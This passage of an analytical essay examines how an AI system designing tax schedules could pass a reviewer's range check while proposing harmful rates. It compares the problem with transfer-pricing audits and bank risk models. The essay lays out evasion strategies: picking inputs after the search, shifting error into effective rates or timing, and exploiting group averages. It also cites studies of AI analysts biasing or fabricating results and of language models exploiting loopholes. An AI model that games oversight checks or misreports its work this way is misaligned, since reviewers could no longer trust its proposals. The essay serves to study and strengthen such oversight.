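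A reviewer with access to the simulator can detect the step back by trying a slightly higher rate. Going from 88 to 89 percent raises simulated revenue by about 0.5 percent, so a designer maximizing only revenue would have gone higher. The reviewer can also rerun the designer's search with the stated goal and no check. That search returns 93 percent instead of 88, which shows that something besides the stated goal affected the proposal.

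Both tests assume that the reviewer has the simulator the designer used. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a company can present a compliant model during an audit and use a different one afterward. A designer could similarly hand over a simulator with a realistic elasticity of 0.45, but a rerun would return 60 percent and the reviewer would notice the mismatch. If it handed over one with an elasticity of 0.09, the rerun would return 88 percent and every number would agree. The reviewer would then need a copy of the simulator saved before the search began.

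### Keeping part of the check private

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study a similar problem. A regulator sends an online platform a list of cases to test whether its model treats two groups equally, and the platform can change its answers for the audit. The regulator checks whether the answers are fair and uses what it already knows about the task to check whether they look like those of a model that does its job properly.

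A platform that knows what the regulator knows can always pass both tests. Some answers must be both fair and plausible, or no honest platform could pass, and a platform that knows which answers these are can give one of them. A published range has the same weakness, because anyone can work out which rates would pass.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the regulator collect its own examples with known correct answers and keep them private, so that the platform has to guess them. The platform's best strategy is to change as few of its real model's answers as possible, but this sometimes produces a set of answers that the regulator recognizes as implausible.

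A tax reviewer cannot hide the published studies but could hide the exact lower limit. Suppose the reviewer draws it at random between 0.07 and 0.3, and a rejected proposal leaves today's 50 percent rate in place. In the simulator, a 77 percent rate raises revenue by 45 percent but passes only 57 percent of the time, so its expected gain is about 26 percent. A 69 percent rate always passes and raises revenue by 33 percent. This is the designer's best choice, and it brings actual revenue within 3 percent of its maximum.

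A fixed limit of 0.3 would deter this designer just as well as the random limit. But it would also flag every sound policy from a simulator with a correct elasticity of 0.2, while the random limit would flag about 43 percent of them.

Keeping the limit secret has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. Public bodies usually have to publish the criteria they use to judge proposals, and nobody can challenge a mistaken limit they cannot see. A designer that can resubmit freely will also find the limit by trial and error. The reviewer could reduce these problems by allowing few resubmissions and publishing the limit after the decision.

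Private evidence may be easier to defend than a private limit. A tax authority could use the simulator to predict the effect of a reform that the authority has evaluated but not yet published. The designer could not have adjusted the simulator to match the result, and the authority could publish the evaluation afterward so that others could check the comparison.

### Choosing the inputs after seeing the rate

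Besides the proposed rate, the check needs values for a, g and the bargaining share, and the right kind of elasticity for comparison. A designer that supplies any of these with its proposal can choose them to make the rate look reasonable.

Each of the four false claims in the table would get a bad rate past the reviewer. The first three assume a published range of 0.2 to 1.

| Claim made after the search | Rate that then passes | Actual revenue below its maximum |
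|---|---|---|
| g is 0.6, although the goal was revenue | 30% | 27% |
| a is 1.5, although tax records give 2 | 76% | 22% |
| 60 percent of the response is bargaining, although none is | 88% | 35% |
| The right range is the one for income before deductions | 92% | 48% |

A designer who knows the check can use the welfare weight to excuse only low rates. The most harmful claim the designer could make is about which kind of elasticity applies. A 92 percent rate implies an elasticity of 0.058, and Neisser's averages for income before deductions start at 0.053, so the designer could defend that rate by claiming to have used this kind of elasticity. The formula behind the 2025 tariffs also used the wrong kind of elasticity.

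The remedy is for the reviewer to settle all of these inputs before the search begins, including what evidence of bargaining would be acceptable.

Other fields already work this way. *Identification Design* (2025) lists several examples, including guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on adjusting trial results for differences between patients. The agency recommends that drug companies specify the method before they see which patients received the drug. The *Journal of Development Economics* lets researchers submit a full analysis plan and, before anyone knows the results, commits in principle to publishing the study.

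*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) proposes a written commitment for people who use AI to analyze data. Before the AI runs anything, they choose one main analysis, state which findings would make them distrust its result, and list what they will disclose whatever the result. They also say whether their team has a stake in the outcome, because a team evaluating a program deserves more scrutiny if it reports to the managers who launched it.

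Holding strictly to the original range can also produce a wrong verdict, for example when the proposal abolishes most deductions. The reviewer could then revise the range but report the verdict under both the original and the revised assumptions.

### Moving the error away from the headline rate

A 60 percent top rate implies an elasticity of 0.44 and looks ordinary. But if the same proposal also withdraws 25 cents of benefits and tax credits for each extra dollar earned, the taxpayer keeps only 15 cents of that dollar. The *effective marginal rate* is then 85 percent, which implies an elasticity of 0.12. If the withdrawal applied throughout the top bracket, actual revenue would be about 27 percent below its maximum.

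CBO (2012) defines the effective marginal rate as the share of an additional dollar of earnings that a person pays in taxes or loses through lower benefits. Adding the tax rate to the rate at which the benefit falls works only if the benefit is tax-free. If the government taxes both earnings and the benefit at 60 percent, losing 25 cents of the benefit costs the taxpayer only 10 cents, and the effective rate is 70 percent.

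In existing tax systems, the headline rate is also often a poor guide to the effective rate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory, Average, and Effective Marginal Tax Rates*, the two rates differed for 46 percent of American taxpayers in 2010, and the effective rate was higher for 29 percent. *Effective Marginal Tax Rates/Benefit Cliffs*, by ASPE, a research office in the US health department, describes cases in which a family that earns more loses at least as much in benefits as it gains in pay. The effective rate is then 100 percent or more, which no positive elasticity could justify as a way to raise revenue.

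Withdrawal rules mostly affect people on low and moderate incomes, and they stop applying once the benefit runs out. A reviewer who inverts only the top rate would therefore miss an error in those rules.

The designer can also exploit the simulator's errors about timing. Suppose it proposes a top rate that alternates each year between 40 and 80 percent. The average rate, 60 percent, passes the check. But a surgeon who postpones a $500,000 bonus from an 80 percent year to a 40 percent year saves $200,000 in tax, and the simulator misses that lost revenue if its taxpayers cannot postpone income. British taxpayers moved about £18 billion of income into an earlier year when the government announced its 50 percent rate in advance, so this kind of response is realistic. A check that inverted the 80 percent rate separately would get an elasticity of 0.17 and flag it if the accepted range started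 at 0.2.

Lowering the income threshold can hide an error in a similar way. The designer can leave the top rate at 60 percent but apply it from $200,000 instead of $400,000. If the Pareto parameter a stays about the same, so does the implied elasticity. But many more people pay the rate, and the simulator may be wrong about how they respond.

The reviewer can catch most of these problems by testing effective rates on example households. The reviewer adds $1,000 to each household's income, applies every tax and benefit rule in the proposal, and records how much of the $1,000 is left. CBO's *Illustrative Examples of Effective Marginal Tax Rates* (2012) takes this approach with three hypothetical households: a single parent with one child, a married couple with two children, and an unmarried person with no children. To catch timing effects, the reviewer would repeat the calculation for each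 year. The reviewer doesn't need access to the simulator but must know how the proposal interacts with every existing program.

### Correct averages and wrong groups

A simulator can have the right elasticity for top earners as a whole and the wrong one for each group within them. Suppose half of top earners' income goes to salaried employees and half to business owners, who can leave money in their companies when taxes are high. The true elasticity is 0.2 for the employees and 0.7 for the owners, but the simulator uses 0.7 for the employees and 0.2 for the owners. The average is 0.45 in both cases.

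Everyone currently pays 60 percent, and the designer may set a separate rate for each group as long as the average stays at 60. In the simulator, the best choice is about 74 percent for owners and 46 percent for employees, which raises simulated revenue by 7 percent. Actual revenue falls by 19 percent because the designer has raised taxes on owners, who respond most to them.

The average rate of 60 percent implies an elasticity of 0.44, and the simulator's elasticity for all top earners together is 0.45. Both agree with the published estimates. Checking the two rates separately would not help much, since they imply elasticities of 0.23 and 0.78, which are both between 0.2 and 1. The reviewer finds the error only by comparing each group's elasticity in the simulator with estimates for that group.

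Elasticity estimates for individual groups are scarce and imprecise. Other things equal, an estimate for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample has a margin of error about three times as wide as the estimate for the full sample. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. *Fairness Auditing* finds a comparable limit in its own setting, where the amount of manipulation an audit cannot rule out depends on the audit's budget, the imbalance between the groups and how much unfairness the auditor tolerates.

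The reviewer could start with the groups that the proposal treats differently. If owners and employees pay the same rate, an error in their estimated relative responsiveness matters much less. If a proposal starts charging them different rates, the reviewer has reason to look for evidence on how both groups respond.

### Choosing the studies

A designer that explains its proposal in a report can cite mainly the studies that support it. For the top 1 percent in Canada, it could cite Smart's estimate of 0.21 and leave out the earlier ones near 0.7. A reviewer who builds the range independently avoids this kind of selection. But AI systems can also produce new estimates from tax data, and a reviewer may struggle to tell whether one of these is typical of what the data show.

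*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured how much an assigned belief can influence an AI analyst's results. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens public support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

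The agents' results tended to match the beliefs they had been given. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to people's attitudes. The two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. They then explored different models, and at the end they tended to report ones that suited their beliefs.

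Reading the final reports revealed little of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of them, and at least two of three human experts accepted 78 percent of a sample of 40. These results suggest that a reviewer who reads only the chosen analysis will rarely find a reason to reject it. However, the experts agreed with one another only weakly, so a pass does not prove that an analysis was sound.

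Similar gaps remained even when Miao and colleagues specified exactly which quantity the agents should estimate. So if the designer also supplies the estimate, a tax reviewer who decides beforehand to use the after-deduction elasticity of the top 1 percent removes only some of the designer's freedom.

Other evidence on unprompted bias is weaker. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which AI analysts inflated their estimates when a prompt explicitly pushed them to, but shifted them only modestly when it hinted at a direction. How much an agent selects may depend on the details of its instructions.

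Miao and colleagues propose detecting selection with the *m-value*, which is twice the share of other defensible analyses of the same data whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. Suppose a designer reports an elasticity of 0.10. The reviewer has AI agents run 1,000 defensible analyses of the same tax data, and 15 of them give 0.10 or less. The m-value is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03, so the designer's estimate is unusually low.

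The method needs many analyses. One of Neisser's six after-deduction averages is very low, at 0.074, but with only six results, even the lowest has an m-value of 0.33, which is not unusual. AI makes larger samples affordable. The immigration comparison used 4,392 analyses and cost about $100.

When Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the human research teams' reported analyses, 13.5 percent were below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. They interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also partly reflect the fact that about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents never tried. A tax reviewer would face the same ambiguity, because an honest but original analysis can also look extreme.

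Records of the search are more direct evidence. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that AI agents leave executable code, which reviewers can use to detect the search for a result and correct for it. A reviewer could therefore require the designer to submit every analysis it ran, not only the one it chose.

Agreement with published results can be misleading too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents that rerun published analyses. Some prompts encouraged them to try alternative approaches and keep the one closest to the original result. With these prompts, one agent's accuracy rose from 62 to 74 percent, and the other's stayed at about 94 percent. But when an analysis could not be completed, both agents stopped reporting this and made up results, partly by copying numbers from the original paper. A designer that aims to match published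 elasticities could get closer to them without making its simulator more realistic.

### Why more parameters leave more room to hide

In the example with employees and owners, the designer controls two tax rates, but the reviewer checks only their average. Raising the owners' rate by one point and lowering the employees' rate by one point leaves that average unchanged. Each of the first such steps away from 60 percent raises revenue by about 0.9 percent in the simulator but lowers it by about the same amount in reality.

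Suppose a policy has n parameters and the reviewer checks m numbers. For a small change in the policy, each checked number changes by approximately a weighted sum of the changes in the parameters. Keeping every checked number fixed therefore means solving m linear equations with n unknowns. If n is larger than m, these equations have at least n − m independent solutions in which some parameters change. With seven tax rates and six thresholds, a single check leaves at least twelve independent ways to change the policy without affecting the checked number.

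The check can miss some changes, but these are harmful only if the simulator is wrong about their effects. If owners really had an elasticity of 0.2 and employees 0.7, the 7 percent gain would be real, and the check would be right to allow the better policy. If the simulator were wrong only about how responsive top earners are in general, the designer could not exploit that error with this change.

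The argument also does not establish how large the damage is. Limiting the parameters that the reviewer cannot check can greatly reduce it. If the rates for owners and employees may differ by at most five points, the designer can choose at most 62.5 and 57.5 percent, and actual revenue falls by about 2.5 percent instead of 19.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* reaches a related conclusion: under certain conditions, optimizing a goal that leaves things out eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. This happens only if the omitted things can fall low enough, and a legal minimum can prevent that. The paper also shows that people can benefit from an incomplete goal if they revise it at regular intervals, based on what the system has neglected so far. A reviewer could do something similar by testing different groups, years and income levels in each proposal.

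Having as many checks as parameters would not fully solve the problem. Many values fall within the published range, so a designer that controls only one parameter can still choose among them, as the step from 93 to 88 percent shows. The reviewer's numbers may also be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same model, finds that under some conditions optimization can be catastrophic even when the system cares about everything people care about, because it may value those things differently.

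### Language models and the loopholes in simulated rules

The closest experiment so far tested AI systems that had to follow rules. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions with rules, such as airlines, patent offices and tax systems. Thirty-two use real regulations in which people had found loopholes that lawmakers, courts or companies later closed. Liu and colleagues removed those fixes. The other 40 contain invented loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

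A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to get a high score. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model predicted each plan's outcome and scored it, and training rewarded high-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule, or *patch*, to close it, and the first model read the patch in the next round.

Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the known loopholes. Much of this ability was there before the training. When Liu and colleagues collected the same number of plans from the untrained model, those plans covered 54 percent. The model may also have read about some of the loopholes, since all of them were publicly documented. Memory is a less likely explanation in the fictional worlds, where the trained model found 52 percent of the planted loopholes and the untrained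 model found 61 percent.

In five of the real cases, Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds to see what the patches would do. The model kept finding new loopholes, and its later plans often used the same trick as before while following the wording of the patches more closely, but its scores mostly peaked early and then declined. The patches made exploitation less rewarding but didn't end it, much as raising the lower limit reduces the loss from a strategic tax designer without eliminating it.

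Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many known loopholes the model eventually found. When asked to judge its own plans, the model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had discovered. A reviewer should therefore not rely on a designer's assurance that its proposal exploits no loopholes.

SocioHack is indirect evidence about range checks. Its models were the regulated party and looked for gaps in rules that others had written, while a tax designer writes the rules and looks for gaps in a reviewer's test. The institutions were simulated, and another language model decided which plans matched a known loophole, although it agreed with human judges in 93 of 100 cases. Like a designer who knows the check, the models could see the rules they had to satisfy, and optimizing for a score was enough to make them search for what those rules allowed.

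Liu and colleagues suggest that governments use the same method to test rules before adopting them, with experts verifying any loophole it finds. A reviewer could test a range check this way with two simulators, one containing a deliberate error and the other, with the error corrected, standing in for reality. The reviewer would train a designer in the first simulator, discard the proposals that fail the check, and measure how much revenue the rest lose in the second. Repeating this with different errors would show which errors the check misses, at least for that designer and those simulators.

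## What happened when regulators compared reported numbers with a normal range

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from companies. For years, tax authorities and bank supervisors have compared the numbers companies report with a normal range. The companies know about the test and save money by passing it, so their incentive is much like that of a designer whose score drops when a reviewer rejects its proposal.

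### Profit margins of multinationals

The subsidiaries of a multinational trade with one another, and the prices they charge affect which country taxes the profit. If a German parent company charges its American subsidiary more for coffee machines, profit moves from the United States to Germany. Most countries therefore require the *arm's length* price, which independent companies would have agreed on. Nobody can observe that price directly, so tax authorities often compare the subsidiary's profit margin with the margins of independent companies that do similar work.

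Tax Notes describes a 1992 United States proposal that would have accepted a company's prices if its operating income fell within a range of independent companies' results over three years. The present rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), include the *interquartile range*, the middle half of those results.

Suppose the American subsidiary sells $100 million of coffee machines a year. It pays its parent $80 million for them and spends $19 million on warehouses and staff, which leaves a profit of $1 million, or 1 percent of sales. The tax authority finds nine independent distributors with profit margins of 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.8, 3.5, 4.1, 5.0, 6.2 and 9.0 percent. The interquartile range runs from the third value to the seventh, or from 2 to 5 percent. The subsidiary's 1 percent margin is below this range, so the authority raises it to the median, 3.5 percent, and taxes another $2.5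 million of income.

Authorities often look at several years together. TPguidelines' *§ 1.482-5(e) Example 3* reproduces an official case in which a subsidiary reports an average loss of $10,000 over three years. The three-year average determines whether the authority may make a correction, and the median for the latest year determines its size.

Correcting to the median gives companies a reason not to report very low margins. If the authority only raised the margin to the edge of the range, the subsidiary could report 1 percent and, if checked, pay only what it would have owed at 2 percent. But the rule also makes it attractive to report 2 percent. At a tax rate of 21 percent, reporting 2 percent instead of 1 costs the subsidiary $210,000, while reporting 1 percent and failing the test costs it $525,000. In a 2021 Spanish case listed in TPguidelines' *§ 1.482-1(e)(2) Determination of arm's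 length range*, a company appealed after the authority moved its margin from below the range to the median.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether reported margins cluster at the lower edge of the range, because each audit uses its own set of independent companies and the files are usually confidential.

### How a multinational can pass the test and still shift profit

The choice of independent companies can decide the result. Under American rules, the authority must consider what each company does, the risks it bears, its contracts and the economic conditions it faces, which leaves room for judgment. Suppose the coffee machine company argues that the two most profitable of the nine distributors are not comparable, and proposes replacing them with two whose margins are −1.0 and 0.8 percent. The interquartile range then runs from 0.8 to 3.5 percent, and the subsidiary's 1 percent passes.

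The test also covers only one side of the transaction. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, the authority should usually test the simplest company involved, one that owns no valuable patents or other unusual assets, because similar independent companies are easier to find. Suppose the whole group earns $20 million on its American coffee machine sales. If the distributor reports an ordinary $3.5 million, the test doesn't show where the other $16.5 million goes. The group could book it with a subsidiary in a low-tax country that owns the patents. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only the top tax rate in a proposal leaves the rest unexamined.

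Sometimes a company can change the benchmark. The American rules let the authority correct a company's income without first establishing a range, for example by using the price the company charges an independent customer. According to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, Cristea and Nguyen pointed out in a 2016 article that using this price as a benchmark gives multinationals a reason to distort it too.

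Suppose a company sells 100,000 machines to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country and 1,000 to an independent shop there. The market price is $100, but the company charges its subsidiary $90. This moves $1 million of profit to the subsidiary, which saves $100,000 in tax if the two countries' tax rates differ by 10 percentage points. To make the internal price look normal, the company can also charge the shop $90, which costs it only $10,000 in revenue. A regulator who compares the two prices will then find no difference.

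Many governments have responded by requiring companies to document how they set their prices and penalizing those that don't. This makes it harder for companies to choose convenient comparisons afterward, but a company that prepares its documents early can still aim for the edge of the range.

### When a bank's own risk estimate determines its costs

Bank regulation offers better evidence because researchers can compare what banks reported with what happened later. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses if borrowers fail to repay. The rules used to require the same capital for nearly every loan to a company. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let large banks calculate the requirement from their own estimate of the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, so a bank with a lower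 estimate needed less capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this affected the estimates of 45 large German banks. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. During that period, a company could have loans from two of these banks, one with a capital requirement that depended on the bank's estimate and one still under the old rules. Both banks had to estimate the company's probability of default.

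For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. If a bank whose requirement did not depend on the estimate put the probability at 0.50 percent, a bank whose requirement did depend on it would typically report between 0.36 and 0.39 percent.

In an earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) found that the lower estimates used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew about the risk.

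This need not mean that anyone falsified an estimate, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud. They found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. The estimates were worst for loans made after the reform, where the gap between estimated and actual default rates was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and 1 point larger in 2010, than for loans made in the year before the reform. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

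Supervisors had examined each of these models before approving it, and banks had to validate them every year. Comparing banks might not have helped much either, because a 25 percent understatement is small compared with the normal variation between them. In European data for the end of 2024, the middle half of large banks had average estimates for big companies between 0.59 and 1.23 percent, with a median of 0.83 percent. A bank at the median that cut its estimate by a quarter would report 0.62 percent, which is still within that range.

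### Comparing several banks' estimates for the same loan

Much of that spread arises because banks lend to different companies. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, avoided this problem by using American loans that several banks had made jointly. Their data cover 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013, with estimates from 15 banks. For each loan, they used the median estimate as the benchmark and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it.

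Some banks consistently reported numbers below the median. They tended to be the banks with the least capital, which benefit most from a lower requirement. The difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point, which could change the required capital for a typical loan by about a third.

Sincere but less cautious judgment doesn't seem to explain why banks with little capital reported lower risk. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude. The estimates of poorly capitalized banks also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, whereas a bank that sincerely saw less risk should set its rates accordingly.

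The median is a weak benchmark because, on average, only 2.4 reporting banks had a share in each loan. If two banks report 0.4 and 0.8 percent, the median is 0.6, and the comparison cannot show which bank is wrong. If every bank understates the risk, the median is also too low, as happened in Germany, where only actual defaults revealed the shared error.

The two studies also differ on which borrowers' risk estimates are most biased. Behn and colleagues find the most understatement for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos find that low capital has a stronger effect on estimates for risky ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the capital formula, in which required capital rises steeply at low default probabilities and more slowly at high ones. An explanation that fits opposite patterns is not very convincing, although the studies measure bias differently. Both studies find that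 banks with more to gain report less risk, so the evidence for that is stronger.

Outside benchmarks also seem to restrain banks. Behn and colleagues report weaker results for companies rated by an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Only 0.1 percent of the companies had such a rating, so this evidence is limited. In the American data, low capital is linked to low estimates mainly for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

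### The European benchmarking exercises

European supervisors now make such comparisons regularly. GlobalCapital's *EBA Finds Wide Variation In Banks’ Risk-Weighted Assets* reports an early finding by the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union's banking regulator, that half of the variation it identified between banks did not come from differences in regulation or in their loans. Under a 2013 directive, banks report their models' results for common benchmark portfolios at least once a year. The directive's *Article 78 Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements* requires supervisors to investigate banks that differ greatly from their peers. Supervisors must take corrective action only if a bank's model clearly understates the capital it needs and differences in actual risk do not explain the gap.

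An unusual estimate is therefore a reason to investigate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/180* (2017) states that an extreme value does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. It also directs supervisors to compare estimates with actual outcomes over the past one and five years, a check that comparing banks with each other cannot replace.

The latest credit report, EBA (2026), gives supervisors' judgments on the deviations they found. Supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they judged about 10 to 13 percent too low without good reason, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5 percent. Honest mistakes should be too high about as often as too low, so the imbalance fits the banks' incentive to understate risk. It could also arise if supervisors examine low estimates more closely.

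When asked how they had used the results of the comparison, supervisors said in 49 percent of responses that they had not used them to identify new cases of understated risk. EBA explains that in many cases supervisors were already dealing with the problem by other means.

Plosser and Santos had warned that formal comparisons might lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. The directive forbids corrections that cause this kind of "herd behaviour". Banks' estimates have moved closer together. Among 40 banks that lend to companies, the range containing nearly all of their average default estimates narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The spread of the middle half barely changed, so the narrowing came from the outliers.

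This narrowing is consistent with either herding or successful correction. Over the same period, regulators standardized the definition of default and issued detailed rules for estimating it, and the European Central Bank reviewed the largest banks' models. The EBA thinks these efforts may explain the narrowing.

Comparing the estimates with actual defaults can help separate the two explanations. Average estimates are now above the ten-year average default rate for every type of loan in the report, a better result than the German one. Banks whose borrowers default more often also tend to report higher estimates. But the groups overlap widely, and the EBA concludes that differences in default rates alone do not justify the remaining spread. For some consumer loans, default rates have risen faster than the estimates since 2022.

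For trading risks, EBA (2026) says in a press release that supervisors considered most deviations justified and that variation between banks in one common risk measure is near its historical low. This low variation is reassuring only if the banks did not reach similar numbers by copying one another.

### Limits that apply even when nobody finds an error

Besides comparing banks, regulators directly limit how far a bank's own estimates can lower its required capital. For home loans, European rules required banks to assume an average loss of at least 10 percent of the amount owed when a borrower defaulted. At the end of 2024, a tenth of banks were practically at this limit, reporting an average of 10.07 percent or less.

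The clustering of estimates at 10 percent does not suggest concealment here, because the rule itself raises lower estimates to that level. Many banks estimate the same losses at below 10 percent in their accounts, where the minimum does not apply. The accounting estimates also leave out an allowance for economic downturns, so the gap between the two figures does not exactly measure the effect of the minimum. New rules reduce the minimum to 5 percent.

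The later Basel III agreement adds an *output floor*, which follows a transitional floor based on the rules before Basel II. Once the new floor is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate required capital, cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The floor works even if nobody can show which model is wrong, but it also penalizes a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate.

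European regulators have given the standard method a smaller role in the benchmarking exercises. The 2017 regulation lets supervisors use it as a benchmark but not as a floor, and the EBA's *Technical Advice on Benchmarking Pursuant to Article 78(9) CRD* expresses doubt that it meaningfully tests whether a bank understates risk. A legal maximum on the top tax rate has the same advantage and drawback as the output floor.

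### How an AI designer's situation differs

Banks and multinationals report every year, so regulators can see how a company's numbers change with its incentives. A reviewer of tax schedules has fewer cases to compare, because a government may adopt only one new schedule in a decade. But a reviewer with access to the AI designer can have it repeat its search many times under different conditions, while a bank supervisor has no way to observe what a bank would have reported in 2009 if it had held more capital.

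The normal range also comes from a different source. Supervisors compare banks with other banks that have the same reason to understate risk. Economists who estimate tax elasticities usually gain nothing if a particular designer's proposal passes, so their estimates should be less likely to share such a bias, despite the selective reporting that Neisser found.

Penalties also work differently for a designer. A multinational that fails the test pays more tax and sometimes a fine. Plosser and Santos note that the bank rules they studied specified no penalty for a poorly performing model, and argue that regulators need ways to encourage unbiased estimates. A designer does not pay fines, so a rejection affects its behavior only if its training or instructions give it a reason to avoid rejection. It might then learn to do so without improving its simulator.

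The most important difference is that bank supervisors can soon observe the outcome. A bank with 10,000 borrowers and a reported average default probability of 0.38 percent should expect about 38 defaults a year, give or take six. If it understates the risk by a quarter, it should see about 51. Defaults cluster in recessions, so a supervisor may need several years of data, but each year adds thousands of new observations.

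Economists observe only one national response to a tax reform, and they have to separate it from the effects of everything else that changed. A 93 percent top rate would lose enough revenue for the government to notice quickly. But an AI designer with information about the check might propose 77 percent, which in the running example raises 12 percent less than the best rate. A recession, or taxpayers moving income from one year to another, could easily cause a shortfall of that size.
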